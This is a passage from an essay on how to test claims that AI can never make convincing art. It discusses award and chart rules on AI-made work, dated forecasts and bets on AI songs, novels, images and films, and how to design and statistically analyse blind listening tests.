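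A better explanation might also come later. Suppose a model writes a poem in 2026 that its developers can't explain, and ten years later researchers trace every word to its causes inside the model. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* asks whether the programmer, "looking back", can explain the result, which suggests that the later explanation would undo the pass. Yet neither the poem nor the process that produced it has changed. Undoing the pass would turn the AI effect into a rule, because the program would stop counting as creative as soon as somebody understood it.

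The alternative is to date the pass, so that the program is permanently recorded as inexplicable in 2026. That avoids the reversal, but it would make passing easier for developers who keep poor records than for careful ones. Either way, the test partly measures what the developers know.

The test is also hard to apply to people. If neuroscientists one day explained exactly how Chopin came to write a mazurka, few listeners would decide that he had not been creative. A defender could reply that nobody will ever explain a human composer that way, but that is a claim about human minds that the test does not support.

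### Whose claim was it?

People who accuse critics of moving the goalposts often join one critic's old claim to another critic's new one. Jefferson demanded felt emotion in 1949, so sceptics didn't invent that standard after losing at chess in 1997, then music, then poetry. A critic who repeats his demand today may be unpersuasive, but isn't retreating to a new position.

The sceptics quoted in newspapers can seem to have changed their standard even if no individual sceptic has. After a computer becomes the best chess player in the world, people who thought chess was the decisive test have little left to say about it, so journalists who want a sceptical comment will call someone who never thought chess mattered much.

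The way to check is to follow named people. For each one, a researcher needs:

- a dated statement, in the person's own words, of what AI would not do
- a result that meets the standard in that statement
- a later statement by the same person about the same ability.

A critic can evade a standard only once some result has met it. Affleck criticised AI writing in 2024 and again in 2026, but no machine had written anything like Shakespeare in between, so he was only repeating himself. Bringsjord is a clearer case of consistency. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) describes him still arguing that fooling people may show only the cunning of a program's creators, nineteen years after he and his colleagues proposed the Lovelace Test. But both dates are before ChatGPT, so a more recent statement from him would be more informative. Hofstadter kept to his standard even after EMI had shaken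 him.

These three cases can't show how common evasion is, because all three involve public figures whose views are easy to look up. A researcher who starts with a complaint from 2026 and searches for an embarrassing old quotation will also find the people who changed their standard and miss those who conceded or kept it. It is better to collect the old claims first and then find out what each author said later. Any who have said nothing since should stay in the count as unknown.

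### Award rules

Institutions are easier to follow than individuals because they publish their standards with dates. Under the Recording Academy's *Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), only human creators can win a Grammy, and a work with no human authorship is ineligible in every category. A work that includes AI material can compete if the human part is relevant to the category and "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial). If the academy accepted Telisha Jones's account of how she makes Xania Monet's songs, her lyrics could compete in a songwriting category, but an AI-generated vocal would not qualify for a performance award.

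Michigan Public's *And the award goes to AI ft. humans* (2023) reported the Grammys' "human creators" rule in June of that year, about two years before AI acts first appeared on Billboard charts, so the academy did not invent the rule in response to their success. Its chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., called the Grammy "the human award", according to MyJoyOnline, which describes whom the academy wants to honour rather than what machines can do.

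The Oscars have recently become stricter about AI. In its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences said that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and told voters to consider how central a human was to the creative authorship. A year later, its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limited the acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and required human authors for screenplays. The Academy told NPR that its rules had always evolved alongside technologies such as sound and colour, according to Michigan Public's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026). No AI had won an Oscar for acting or writing, so the Academy tightened its rules without replacing a test that a machine had passed.

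The new rule does spoil James Cameron's test, an Oscar for best screenplay. While the rule lasts, an AI can't openly win, however well it writes, so years without a win are no evidence that he was right to doubt it. Asking the academy's writers to judge scripts in a blind test would come closer to what he had in mind.

### Chart rules

Australia's official charts are a clearer case of an institution changing its standard after a success. In May 2026 the producer Josh Fawaz reached number two on the chart of Australian singles with a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer". He later updated the credits to disclose AI-generated vocals and drums, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Luminate launches AI music identification framework*. On 25 August the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA, 2026) announced that it would bar wholly AI-generated tracks, starting with the chart dated 31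 August. ARIA has since said that the cover does not meet the new requirements.

ARIA (2026) still states in its code of practice that the charts' purpose is to "accurately report on music consumption in Australia". But the same code now excludes any track for which AI generated all or the primary portion of the creative elements, however many Australians play it. The charts therefore no longer measure quite what they did, and could mislead anyone who reads them as a full record of what people listen to.

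That doesn't make the rule an evasion, because ARIA had not claimed that AI songs could never be popular, and it gives its reasons openly. Its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said that a chart rewarding "unlicensed AI output" would undercut the recorded music that ARIA exists to represent. The rule follows principles from the international industry body IFPI (2026), which require an authorised and lawful AI service, a track made substantially by people, and no concerns about manipulated streams. None of these conditions is about quality. The first also protects record companies' income, which gives their trade associations a financial reason to want it.

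ARIA's new standard is fairly specific. The Legal 500's *Human Creativity Over AI-Generated Recordings* (2026) explains that a track counts as AI-generated if AI produced a primary part of it, such as the lead vocal, and as AI-assisted if a person wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments. Enforcing the standard will be harder, because ARIA relies partly on artists' answers about how they used AI. A singer could perform lyrics written by a chatbot, and nothing in the recording would reveal where they came from.

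Other charts treat AI songs differently. Milmo (2026) reported in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts* that Sweden's official chart excluded a song that had topped the Swedish Spotify rankings. Billboard has promised to label AI songs but has not barred them. A recording that is equally popular in the United States and Australia could therefore be a hit on the American charts and missing from the Australian ones.

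Charts have also excluded popular songs made by people. In 2019, according to a Miami Herald column, Billboard removed Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" from its country chart while it was becoming one of the biggest songs in America. Nobody took this as a sign that he couldn't make a hit. Similarly, if no AI-generated song appears on the ARIA charts after August 2026, that will show that ARIA is enforcing its rule, not that machines can't make songs Australians want to hear. To find out whether they can, researchers would need play counts that include the excluded tracks, with reliable labels for those made by AI.

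## What dated forecasts, bets and markets show

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published four predictions about what computers would do within ten years. One was the chess forecast that Deep Blue fulfilled thirty years late. Another was that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Simon and Newell had some reason for hope, since a computer at the University of Illinois had already composed a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*. But no program had won such recognition from critics by 1968, and Cope's EMI, the earliest strong candidate, produced its Chopin-style mazurka more than 25 years after the deadline.

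### Which claims people remember

Critics of AI remember the chess forecast but pay much less attention to the one about music. Lists of embarrassing statements about machines and art usually feature sceptics, because a failed "never" makes a good story when quoted beside a new song. When a sceptic turns out to be right, nothing happens to remind people of the prediction. People even remember Hofstadter as having been proved wrong by EMI, although he was right that nobody would soon sell a twenty-dollar box that composed like Chopin.

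Suppose 100 people each named something AI would not do within ten years, and 80 of them were right. If people still quote 18 of the 20 wrong predictions but only 4 of the 80 right ones, then 82% of the quoted predictions (18 of 22) failed, compared with 20% of all the predictions made.

A claim that AI will "never" do something, with no deadline, can only be settled by being proven wrong. Every settled claim of this kind has therefore failed, so counting them can't show how often sceptics are right. To estimate a base rate, the share of comparable past claims that turned out true, researchers need claims with a deadline and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

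Forecasts of rapid AI progress can also miss their deadlines. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* how he publicly disputed this and how an investor, Damion Hankejh, then offered to raise a bet against it to $10 million. Most researchers would say that no such system existed at the end of 2025.

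### Songs and best-sellers in the surveys of researchers

The longest series of dated forecasts about AI and art comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and asked when AI would be able to do various tasks. Three of the tasks concern songs and stories:

- **Top 40 song:** "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40." The system has to produce the whole song as an audio file.
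- **Song by a given artist:** The example is a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by Taylor Swift.
- **Best-seller:** The task is to write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to" the best-seller list of the New York Times.

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as the years by which they think a task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. A reported year of 2027 therefore means that the respondents as a group thought success by then was about as likely as not.

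*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 forecasts, which were 11.4 years for the Top 40 song, 10.8 years for the song by a given artist and 33 years for the best-seller. The table also includes a separate survey from 2019, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes. The 2023 forecast for the song by a given artist comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and the other two 2023 forecasts come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

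| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | 2027 | earlier than in 2016 | before 2030 |
| Song by a given artist | 2027 | – | by 2028 |
| Best-seller | 2049 | 2034 | before 2030 |

The forecasts for songs hardly changed, while the one for the best-seller moved about twenty years earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that the first fifteen years of that shift may reflect the arrival of transformer-based language models. It also overstates the shift, because it gives the 2016 forecast as 2059, while the original paper gives 2049.

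Smaller changes in these forecasts probably mean little. Only 27 people answered the question about the best-seller in 2016, and the way researchers ask such questions affects the answers a lot. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others how likely this was by certain years. The answers implied 17 years for one group and 34 for the other. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecasts came only one year closer on average, and 11 moved further away.

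The latest survey had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. They answered in December 2024, before any of the chart successes of 2025 and 2026, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in the latest survey. The article doesn't cover songs or books. Its figures suggest that researchers expect faster progress in general, but the best-seller and song forecasts moved so differently between 2016 and 2023 that the overall trend is a poor guide to either.

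### Whether anything has met the wording

No AI song is known to have reached the American Top 40; "Rubberz" peaked at number 58. But the survey's criterion is a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, which doesn't strictly require an actual hit. In 2023, Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. A good enough song by an unknown act could still sell almost nothing for lack of promotion. Fame or controversy could also carry a mediocre song into the Top 40.

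The wording also doesn't specify how much people may help. Several tasks that AI Impacts added later, such as building a website that takes payments, require the system to work "without more input from humans". The tasks about songs and best-sellers date from 2016 and have no such condition. MEOMERU's song, for which two producers wrote the lyrics, might count as an AI song on a generous reading, but it topped the charts in South Korea rather than the United States. It is undecided whether AI can already write a song good enough for the American Top 40, though one that got there mainly on its merits would settle the matter.

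Testing the task about a given artist requires experienced listeners to compare a new song by the artist with an AI imitation in a blind test. None of the listening tests of modern systems in *Echoes of Humanity* or the Deezer survey did this. The closest case is the Eastman faculty's much earlier mistake about EMI's mazurka, but a person played that piece, and Chopin was long dead, so there was no new work of his to compare it with.

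No book on the New York Times best-seller list is known to have been written mainly by AI. The task has the same weakness as the Top 40 task, since sales depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing as well as the writing. AlphaPolis's prize-winning fantasy novel shows that readers can like such a book, but a Japanese web contest is an easier test than the American list.

None of the three forecasts from 2016 has reached its date yet, but forecasts for two other tasks in the same survey have. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade within 9.6 years, and ChatGPT could arguably do this by early 2023, about three years ahead of the forecast. They gave it the same chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within 5.6 years, which meant early 2022, but in late 2023 researchers still expected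 that to take several more years. These two results don't prove that the forecasts were badly calibrated, because some tasks should arrive before their 50% date and others after it.

### A bet on prize-level books and screenplays

On 30 December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. Their terms, published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. One task is to write "Pulitzer-caliber" fiction and non-fiction books, and another is to write "Oscar-caliber" screenplays, both with almost no human help.

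Neither task requires winning a prize, so the Academy's rule that screenplays need human authors doesn't affect the bet. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide what counts as "caliber". The judges may also count a task that nobody has attempted, if they think it could be done with roughly a million dollars' worth of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This keeps Brundage from losing just because no company wanted a machine-written screenplay, but it requires the judges to estimate a system's ability without seeing its work.

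The result of the bet may not show whether machines can write prize-level books or screenplays. Brundage needs machines to succeed at only eight of the ten tasks, so he could win even if they failed at both writing tasks, though they would then have to succeed at all the others, including making Nobel-level scientific discoveries. Marcus could win even if machines had written a superb novel, provided they failed at three other tasks. For anyone interested in writing, the judges' decisions on the writing tasks will matter much more than who wins.

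The other tasks include following the plot of an unseen film, writing accurate obituaries, learning new video games quickly and writing bug-free code. Most have little to do with whether machines can make art. Marcus and Brundage chose the tasks to test for general intelligence, and they agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of it.

Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, but these odds are weaker evidence of his confidence than they seem. In an ordinary bet on those terms, he would need a better than 91% chance of winning (20,000 ÷ 22,000) to expect a profit. Here, both men have promised to give their share to charity whoever wins, and the winner only chooses which charity gets the loser's money. The announcement does say that Brundage was very confident, and that readers should not infer Marcus's own estimate from the odds.

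In January 2025, 54 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to the site's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The bet had only recently begun, so this is little evidence of what forecasters would think after the progress of 2025 and 2026. The forecast also covered the whole bet, and many of the forecasters may have doubted the scientific discoveries more than the screenplays.

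### The bet on five pictures

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that an image generator would manage requests requiring compositionality within three years, a deadline that has now passed. Compositionality here means the ability to put the right parts together in the right way. Image generators of the time could draw a fox and an astronaut, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut.

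They agreed on five prompts. Besides the fox, the prompts described a raven with a key in its mouth on a woman's shoulder, a cat in a top hat in a factory, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Each prompt also named a style, such as stained glass or pixel art. The model would get ten attempts at each, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one attempt was right in every detail. If they couldn't agree, the writer Gwern would decide.

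Three months later, Alexander, who had helped write the bet's rules, announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) that Google's Imagen had won it for him. He admitted that Imagen still failed with the raven and the fox, so he needed the other three pictures to be right. Readers objected that they weren't. He surveyed people about the pictures, retracted his claim and added it to a public list of his mistakes, as Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* records.

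Forecasters then made a similar mistake. In December 2022, Metaculus asked whether an image model would win Scott Alexander's bet in 2023, as judged by Edwin Chen, who had tested earlier models. According to Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, but the answer was no.

A model passed before the original deadline. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* reports that Google's Imagen 3 succeeded on four of the five prompts, failing only on the stained-glass raven, with just four attempts at each prompt instead of ten. In 2025 Alexander claimed victory again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

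In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he had won the specific bet, but objected to the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered compositionality. His objection is partly fair, because the five prompts were a proxy for a much wider ability, and a model could handle all five and still make mistakes on a scene with ten objects. But the bet was worth making because the general question was so hard to settle.

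People expecting progress were wrong in their forecasts for three months and for 2023, but right in their forecast for three years. Someone who stopped following the bet after the retraction would remember it as hype, while the doubters' defeat would be all that someone who heard only about 2025 remembered.

### The price of a film from one prompt

Alexander also created the best-known market on AI film, on Manifold, a website where people trade play money on the answers to questions. Traders buy shares in "yes" or "no", and the price of "yes" serves as the market's estimate of its probability. The answer to *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* will be "yes" if a system can do this from a prompt, such as Alexander's example of a request for a 120-minute crossover of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio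 film, though it needn't pass for one completely. The system needn't be public, but somebody has to confirm that it exists.

In early April 2025, one trader bought "no" shares, which lowered the price from 39% to 37%. The price on Manifold was 38% in late May and had fallen to 26% by 18 April 2026. The latest price found was 32% on 10 June 2026, with 4,463 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

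The price could fall even if video generators were improving as fast as before, because the deadline came eleven months closer between May 2025 and April 2026. The price would tend to fall unless progress was fast enough to make up for the lost time. One trader quoted by Manifold in April 2025 pointed out that generators could barely make a five-second clip and asked whether full films were 25% closer than a year before.

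Some of the uncertainty is about the wording. On Manifold, one trader asked whether a prompt could be as long as the system would accept, and another replied that feeding in a complete script probably shouldn't count. Traders have also disagreed about what counts as "high-quality". Since Alexander decides the answer, the price partly reflects guesses about his judgement. One trader set up a separate market on how he would decide.

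The odds seem to depend heavily on the required quality. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie* stood at 68% in September 2024. It requires only a film on the level of *The Room*, a drama famous for being bad, with a minimally coherent plot and nothing "too painful" to sit through. That price is about 30 percentage points above the main market's, but the comparison is rough because only 205 people had traded in the low-quality market and its price dates from several months before the earliest one found for the main market. FutureSearch's version requires a film of at least 90 minutes by 1 January 2028, so a film made that February could meet Alexander's terms but would miss FutureSearch's deadline.

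An amateur experiment from 2026 suggests that length and cost are no longer the main obstacles. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes a feature-length film made with language models. At ten cents per second of video, the finished film would cost $645.40, which implies a length of about 108 minutes. Another 45,007 seconds of footage were discarded, about seven for every second kept, bringing the total to $5,146.10, a tiny amount by Hollywood standards. But the author's preferred generator could only make clips of 4 to 12 seconds and could not extend them, so a film of that length needs at least 538 clips that match. The author judged that video generators were still "pretty bad".

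The result fits the prices fairly well. A long film is possible now, and a bad but watchable one may not be far off, but one comparable to a studio production needs better images and far more consistency. *Sanxingdui* required nearly a hundred people and still had characters whose appearance changed. However, market prices only summarize traders' opinions, and traders risk little by being wrong when they bet play money.

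### Too few results for a base rate

Only two of these separate forecasts about art have been clearly settled, and both were optimistic. Simon and Newell were wrong about music, and Alexander was right about pictures. Even if these two results were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, and they are not random, since both forecasts are well known. The Metaculus question about 2023 concerned the same five pictures as Alexander's bet, so it doesn't count as a third independent case.

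Forecasts from other fields add more cases, but they are less comparable. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would reach at most one of several milestones by a set date. In comments on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, which covers the period to the end of 2025, one of them wrote that they would very probably lose. He said he had expected progress to be slower and had failed to notice that existing trends already pointed to a loss. People who collect sceptics' mistakes could also record that he conceded before he had to.

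Experts have also been too cautious about computer programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems, about five years earlier than forecast. Experts may not make the same mistake about film, because a program can't check a screenplay the way it can check whether code works.

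The twenty-year change in the best-seller forecast shows that researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed with those surveyed in 2016, but it doesn't establish that the earlier forecast was wrong. If no machine-written book is good enough for the best-seller list by 2035, the 2016 forecast will look better than the 2023 one.

More results are coming soon. The date forecast in 2016 for the Top 40 song falls in 2027, the Marcus and Brundage bet ends in December 2027, and the film market closes in early 2028. These results will add few independent cases, because a single large improvement in AI could make a hit song, a good screenplay and a watchable film possible at about the same time.

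## How to record and test a claimed limit

Suppose a folk singer says in a radio interview, "AI will never write a convincing song, because it has never lost anyone." To check this, a researcher has to turn her claim into a test that she would accept before anyone knows the result. The researcher can use the rules that forecasting sites have published for wording questions so that people can settle them later, and a method that psychologists have developed for opponents to design an experiment together.

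### The singer's words and her reason

The researcher should record who spoke, when, and the exact words, with enough of the conversation to show what the speaker was answering. If a presenter had asked whether a computer might win next year's song contest, "never" may have been a loose way of saying "not next year". The researcher should keep the original sentence unchanged next to the testable version, which is a separate claim.

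Her reason is worth recording too, because it may lead to a prediction. If songs about loss need a writer who has lost someone, listeners should pick out AI's songs about loss more easily than its songs about parties. If they pick out both equally often because the voices sound metallic, AI has failed to convince them, but the result doesn't support her explanation. Better voice software might then be enough to disprove her claim.

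### A record for "AI will never write a convincing song"

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that the site credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The question writer imagines handing the question to a genuine clairvoyant and considers whether the clairvoyant could answer it definitively. A clairvoyant who had heard every song of the next fifty years still couldn't say whether any of them was "convincing", because the claim doesn't specify who has to be convinced. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrower ones. For example, instead of asking whether the United States will decline as a world power, forecasters can ask whether it will lose first place in the GDP rankings and whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency.

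The singer and the researcher might agree on this narrower version of her claim:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker, date and words | A folk singer, radio interview, 1 December 2026: "AI will never write a convincing song, because it has never lost anyone." |
| Reason and prediction | A songwriter must have felt loss to write about it. Listeners will pick out AI songs about loss more often than other AI songs. |
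| Task | A folk song in English with lyrics and singing, two to four minutes long, as a finished recording |
| Human contribution | One prompt of at most fifty words, which the researchers write in advance |
| Attempts and cost | The first song from each prompt counts. There is no cost limit, but the researchers report the cost. |
| Judges | 600 adults who listen to folk music every week, each judging one pair of songs |
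| Human comparison works | 100 songs drawn at random from folk songs that record labels released in the previous six months, half of them about loss |
| Pass mark | AI passes if the result rules out that listeners identify its song 60% of the time or more. |
| Deadlines and her probabilities | End of 2027: 2%. End of 2030: 5%. End of 2035: 8%. |
| Refutation | A pass, followed by a second pass with new songs and new listeners |
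| Disputes | An arbiter whom both sides name now, and a substitute |
| If nobody runs the test | The deadline counts for neither side. |

The singer doesn't specify in her sentence how much people may help the AI. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* explains that AI music ranges from music made by fully autonomous systems to music that people steer by selecting, editing or constraining what a program suggests. If she meant that AI would fail even with a lot of help, little would be left to test, because listeners have already mistaken such songs for human ones. The table therefore covers songs that AI makes from a single prompt, for which the evidence is still missing.

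Limiting the number of attempts matters as much as forbidding people to edit. If only one in fifty of a program's songs is convincing, someone who generates a hundred has about an 87% chance of getting at least one that is (1 − 0.98^100), and can find it with a good ear. A test of the best song in a hundred therefore measures both the program and the person's ear. Cost was essential to Hofstadter's claim about a twenty-dollar music box, but it matters less here because the singer's claim doesn't depend on it.

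The pass mark of 60% is the score a group would average if one listener in five could always hear which song is AI's and the others guessed (20% + half of 80%). The singer might prefer a stricter mark, such as 55%, which corresponds to one listener in ten. Either is reasonable, but she has to choose before the test.

She also needs to agree that a company must pass the test twice. If twenty companies each ran the test once with songs that listeners could identify exactly 60% of the time, there would be a 64% chance that at least one company passed by luck. Requiring two passes reduces that chance to about 5%.

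### The instructions for listeners

The listeners should hear two songs, one by AI and one by people, and answer "Which of these songs did AI make?" *Melody or Machine* used a different question, "Which song sounds more realistic?" A listener might find a polished AI song more realistic than a rough home recording and still know which one AI made.

If the researchers also want to know which song people like better, they should ask a separate group of listeners. In Chang and Jing's experiment, listeners' ratings of a melody were linked to who they thought had written it, even when the program had written every melody they rated. Asking people to look for the AI song could therefore affect how much they like it.

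The listeners must choose one of the two songs, because guessing gives an expected score of 50% only when there are two possible answers. Figueiredo and colleagues also allowed answers such as "neither" and "can't tell", which made up 43% of the total. Researchers who allow such answers need to decide in advance how to count them.

All the recordings should have the same format and loudness. In the Brazilian test, the AI songs were encoded at 192 kilobits per second and the human ones at 320. Figueiredo and colleagues thought this difference was too small to matter, and they may well be right, but converting all the files to the same bitrate would have removed the doubt. They also kept only listeners who both knew and identified the opening of Beethoven's Fifth, which left 337 of the 504 people who reached that step. This rule removes inattentive listeners, but also attentive ones who don't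 know the symphony, so the record should include it from the start.

### Loopholes, changes and disputes

Even with these rules, AI could pass the test in a way that neither side had in mind, for example by reproducing an obscure human song almost note for note. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a forecasting question can fail to capture the uncertainty its author cares about. A simple remedy for copying is to compare each AI song with a large database of recordings and disqualify close copies.

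Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell food made from a cultured animal product for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what counted as "regularly" selling such food, or even as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide. It is better to choose the arbiter at the beginning, when neither side knows whom a particular choice would favor.

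No one can foresee every dispute. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* contrasts writing detailed rules in advance with stating general principles and a procedure for working out the details when they are needed. The song test can use both. A rule can fix the length of the song, but nobody knows what music software will look like in 2035, so the arbiter also needs a principle, such as "after the prompt, no person may make any choice that affects the song". If a future program asks the user to choose an instrument, the arbiter can decide that answering is not allowed.

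If the two sides change a rule, they should keep the old version. Metaculus' *Question template* has a change log with the date, person and summary of each change. The forecasting dictionary that includes *Best practices for question writing* numbers its releases like software versions, according to its *Guidelines*. A forecast made under version 1 should be scored under version 1. Otherwise the singer could agree to a stricter pass mark in 2029 and make her 2026 forecast look better than it was.

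The headline should be written as carefully as the rules. In its *Question Approval Checklist*, Metaculus asks moderators to check that a question's headline doesn't make a stronger or weaker claim than its resolution criteria. Passing this test would justify the headline "Folk fans mostly can't identify AI songs", but not "AI masters songwriting".

### Designing the test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design and run a study together. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports one such study and includes the best-known protocol. Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a famous reasoning error, and Barbara Mellers was their arbiter.

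In the original experiments, people read about Linda, a former student activist. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group. He expected the error to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman expected it to remain.

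In the first experiment on Linda, the error remained, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed leaving out an unrelated item that people had also judged, and the error disappeared when his phrase was used. Kahneman proposed adding several unrelated items, and the error came back. They had agreed that each side could propose one more study after the first, so they stopped there and wrote separate interpretations. Neither was persuaded, but they had learned that the unrelated items mattered, which neither side's original theory had emphasised.

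Several recommendations from Mellers and colleagues apply to the song test. Each side should look for results that would change its mind at least a little, and say in advance how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter writes these predictions down so that nobody can misremember them. The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. Mellers and colleagues advise both sides to accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive and to let each propose one more. The singer could then use hers to test whole albums without being accused of changing the standard after seeing the results.

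People who have tried adversarial collaboration rarely report switching sides. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. No one said that the results had supported the opponent more. Both sides can't be right about that if the results favored one of them, but many of the studies had mixed results.

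Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, and most thought the work was better than their other research. These opinions come only from people who had finished or nearly finished a project, so they probably make the method look easier than it is. Participants advised others to choose an arbiter both sides trust and to write down what they agree on, "almost as a contract". One arbiter analysed the results without knowing which condition was which, so she couldn't favour either side. The arbiter of the song test could do the same if someone else replaced the labels "AI" and "human" with "A" and "B".

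### How many answers a blind test needs

Listeners who are only guessing will identify the AI song about 50% of the time. Suppose a group is right in 60 of 100 independent trials. Guessing alone would produce a score of 60 or more in about one test in 35. The 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in 95% of such tests, is about 50% to 69%. So the group may be barely better than guessing, or it may be able to identify the AI song about two times in three.

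For a result near 50%, about 385 trials narrow the 95% interval to plus or minus 5 percentage points. The formula is 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05², where 1.96 is the number of standard errors for 95% coverage and 0.05 is the margin. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many trials, or about 1,540, because the margin is squared.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. A hundred answers from ten people usually provide less evidence than a hundred answers from a hundred people, because someone with a good ear will be right again and again. The record therefore specifies only one pair per listener.

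### Why finding no difference does not show equality

Suppose listeners can really identify the AI song 55% of the time. A test with 100 trials would have only about a 13% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from guessing (at the usual 5% level). The other 87% of the time, a careless researcher would conclude that nobody can tell AI songs from human ones.

Medical researchers have made this mistake with more serious consequences. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that included 100 patients, although its own calculation called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the researchers considered important. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage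 points. Of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, only 5 were statistically significant individually, but together the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Small listening tests that each "found no difference" might likewise show one if combined.

Figueiredo and colleagues write that listeners in the Brazilian test could not tell AI songs from human ones in random pairs, where they were right 53% of the time. If about half of the roughly 700 answers that named one song were about random pairs, the 95% interval is about 48% to 58%. That range is consistent with guessing, but also with about one listener in six reliably hearing the difference. It is safer to conclude that any ability to tell the songs apart was fairly small.

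An equivalence test can support a conclusion like that. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that no test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but that researchers can show it is too small to matter, provided they decide in advance how small that is. For the song test, they might say that any true score between 45% and 55% is as good as guessing. They then run two tests:

1. Can they reject the possibility that the true score is 45% or lower?
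2. Can they reject the possibility that it is 55% or higher?

Testers can treat listeners' performance as practically equivalent to guessing if one test shows that accuracy is above 45% and another shows that it is below 55%. With the usual 5% level for each test, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies between those two limits.

Lakens also notes that a result can be both different from zero and equivalent to it for practical purposes. If 10,000 listeners were right 52% of the time, they would almost certainly be hearing a difference, but one too small for most people to care about. A result can also be neither, as the 53% from Brazil would be with limits of 45% and 55%. With limits of 40% and 60% it would count as equivalent, so researchers must choose the limits before seeing the data.

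Showing equivalence takes more data than many people expect. If listeners are guessing, a test with limits of 45% and 55% needs about 860 independent trials for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. With 385 trials, the chance is about one in four. That may help explain why researchers often skip equivalence testing. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in nearly all of those he checked, the claim was based on a non-significant result.

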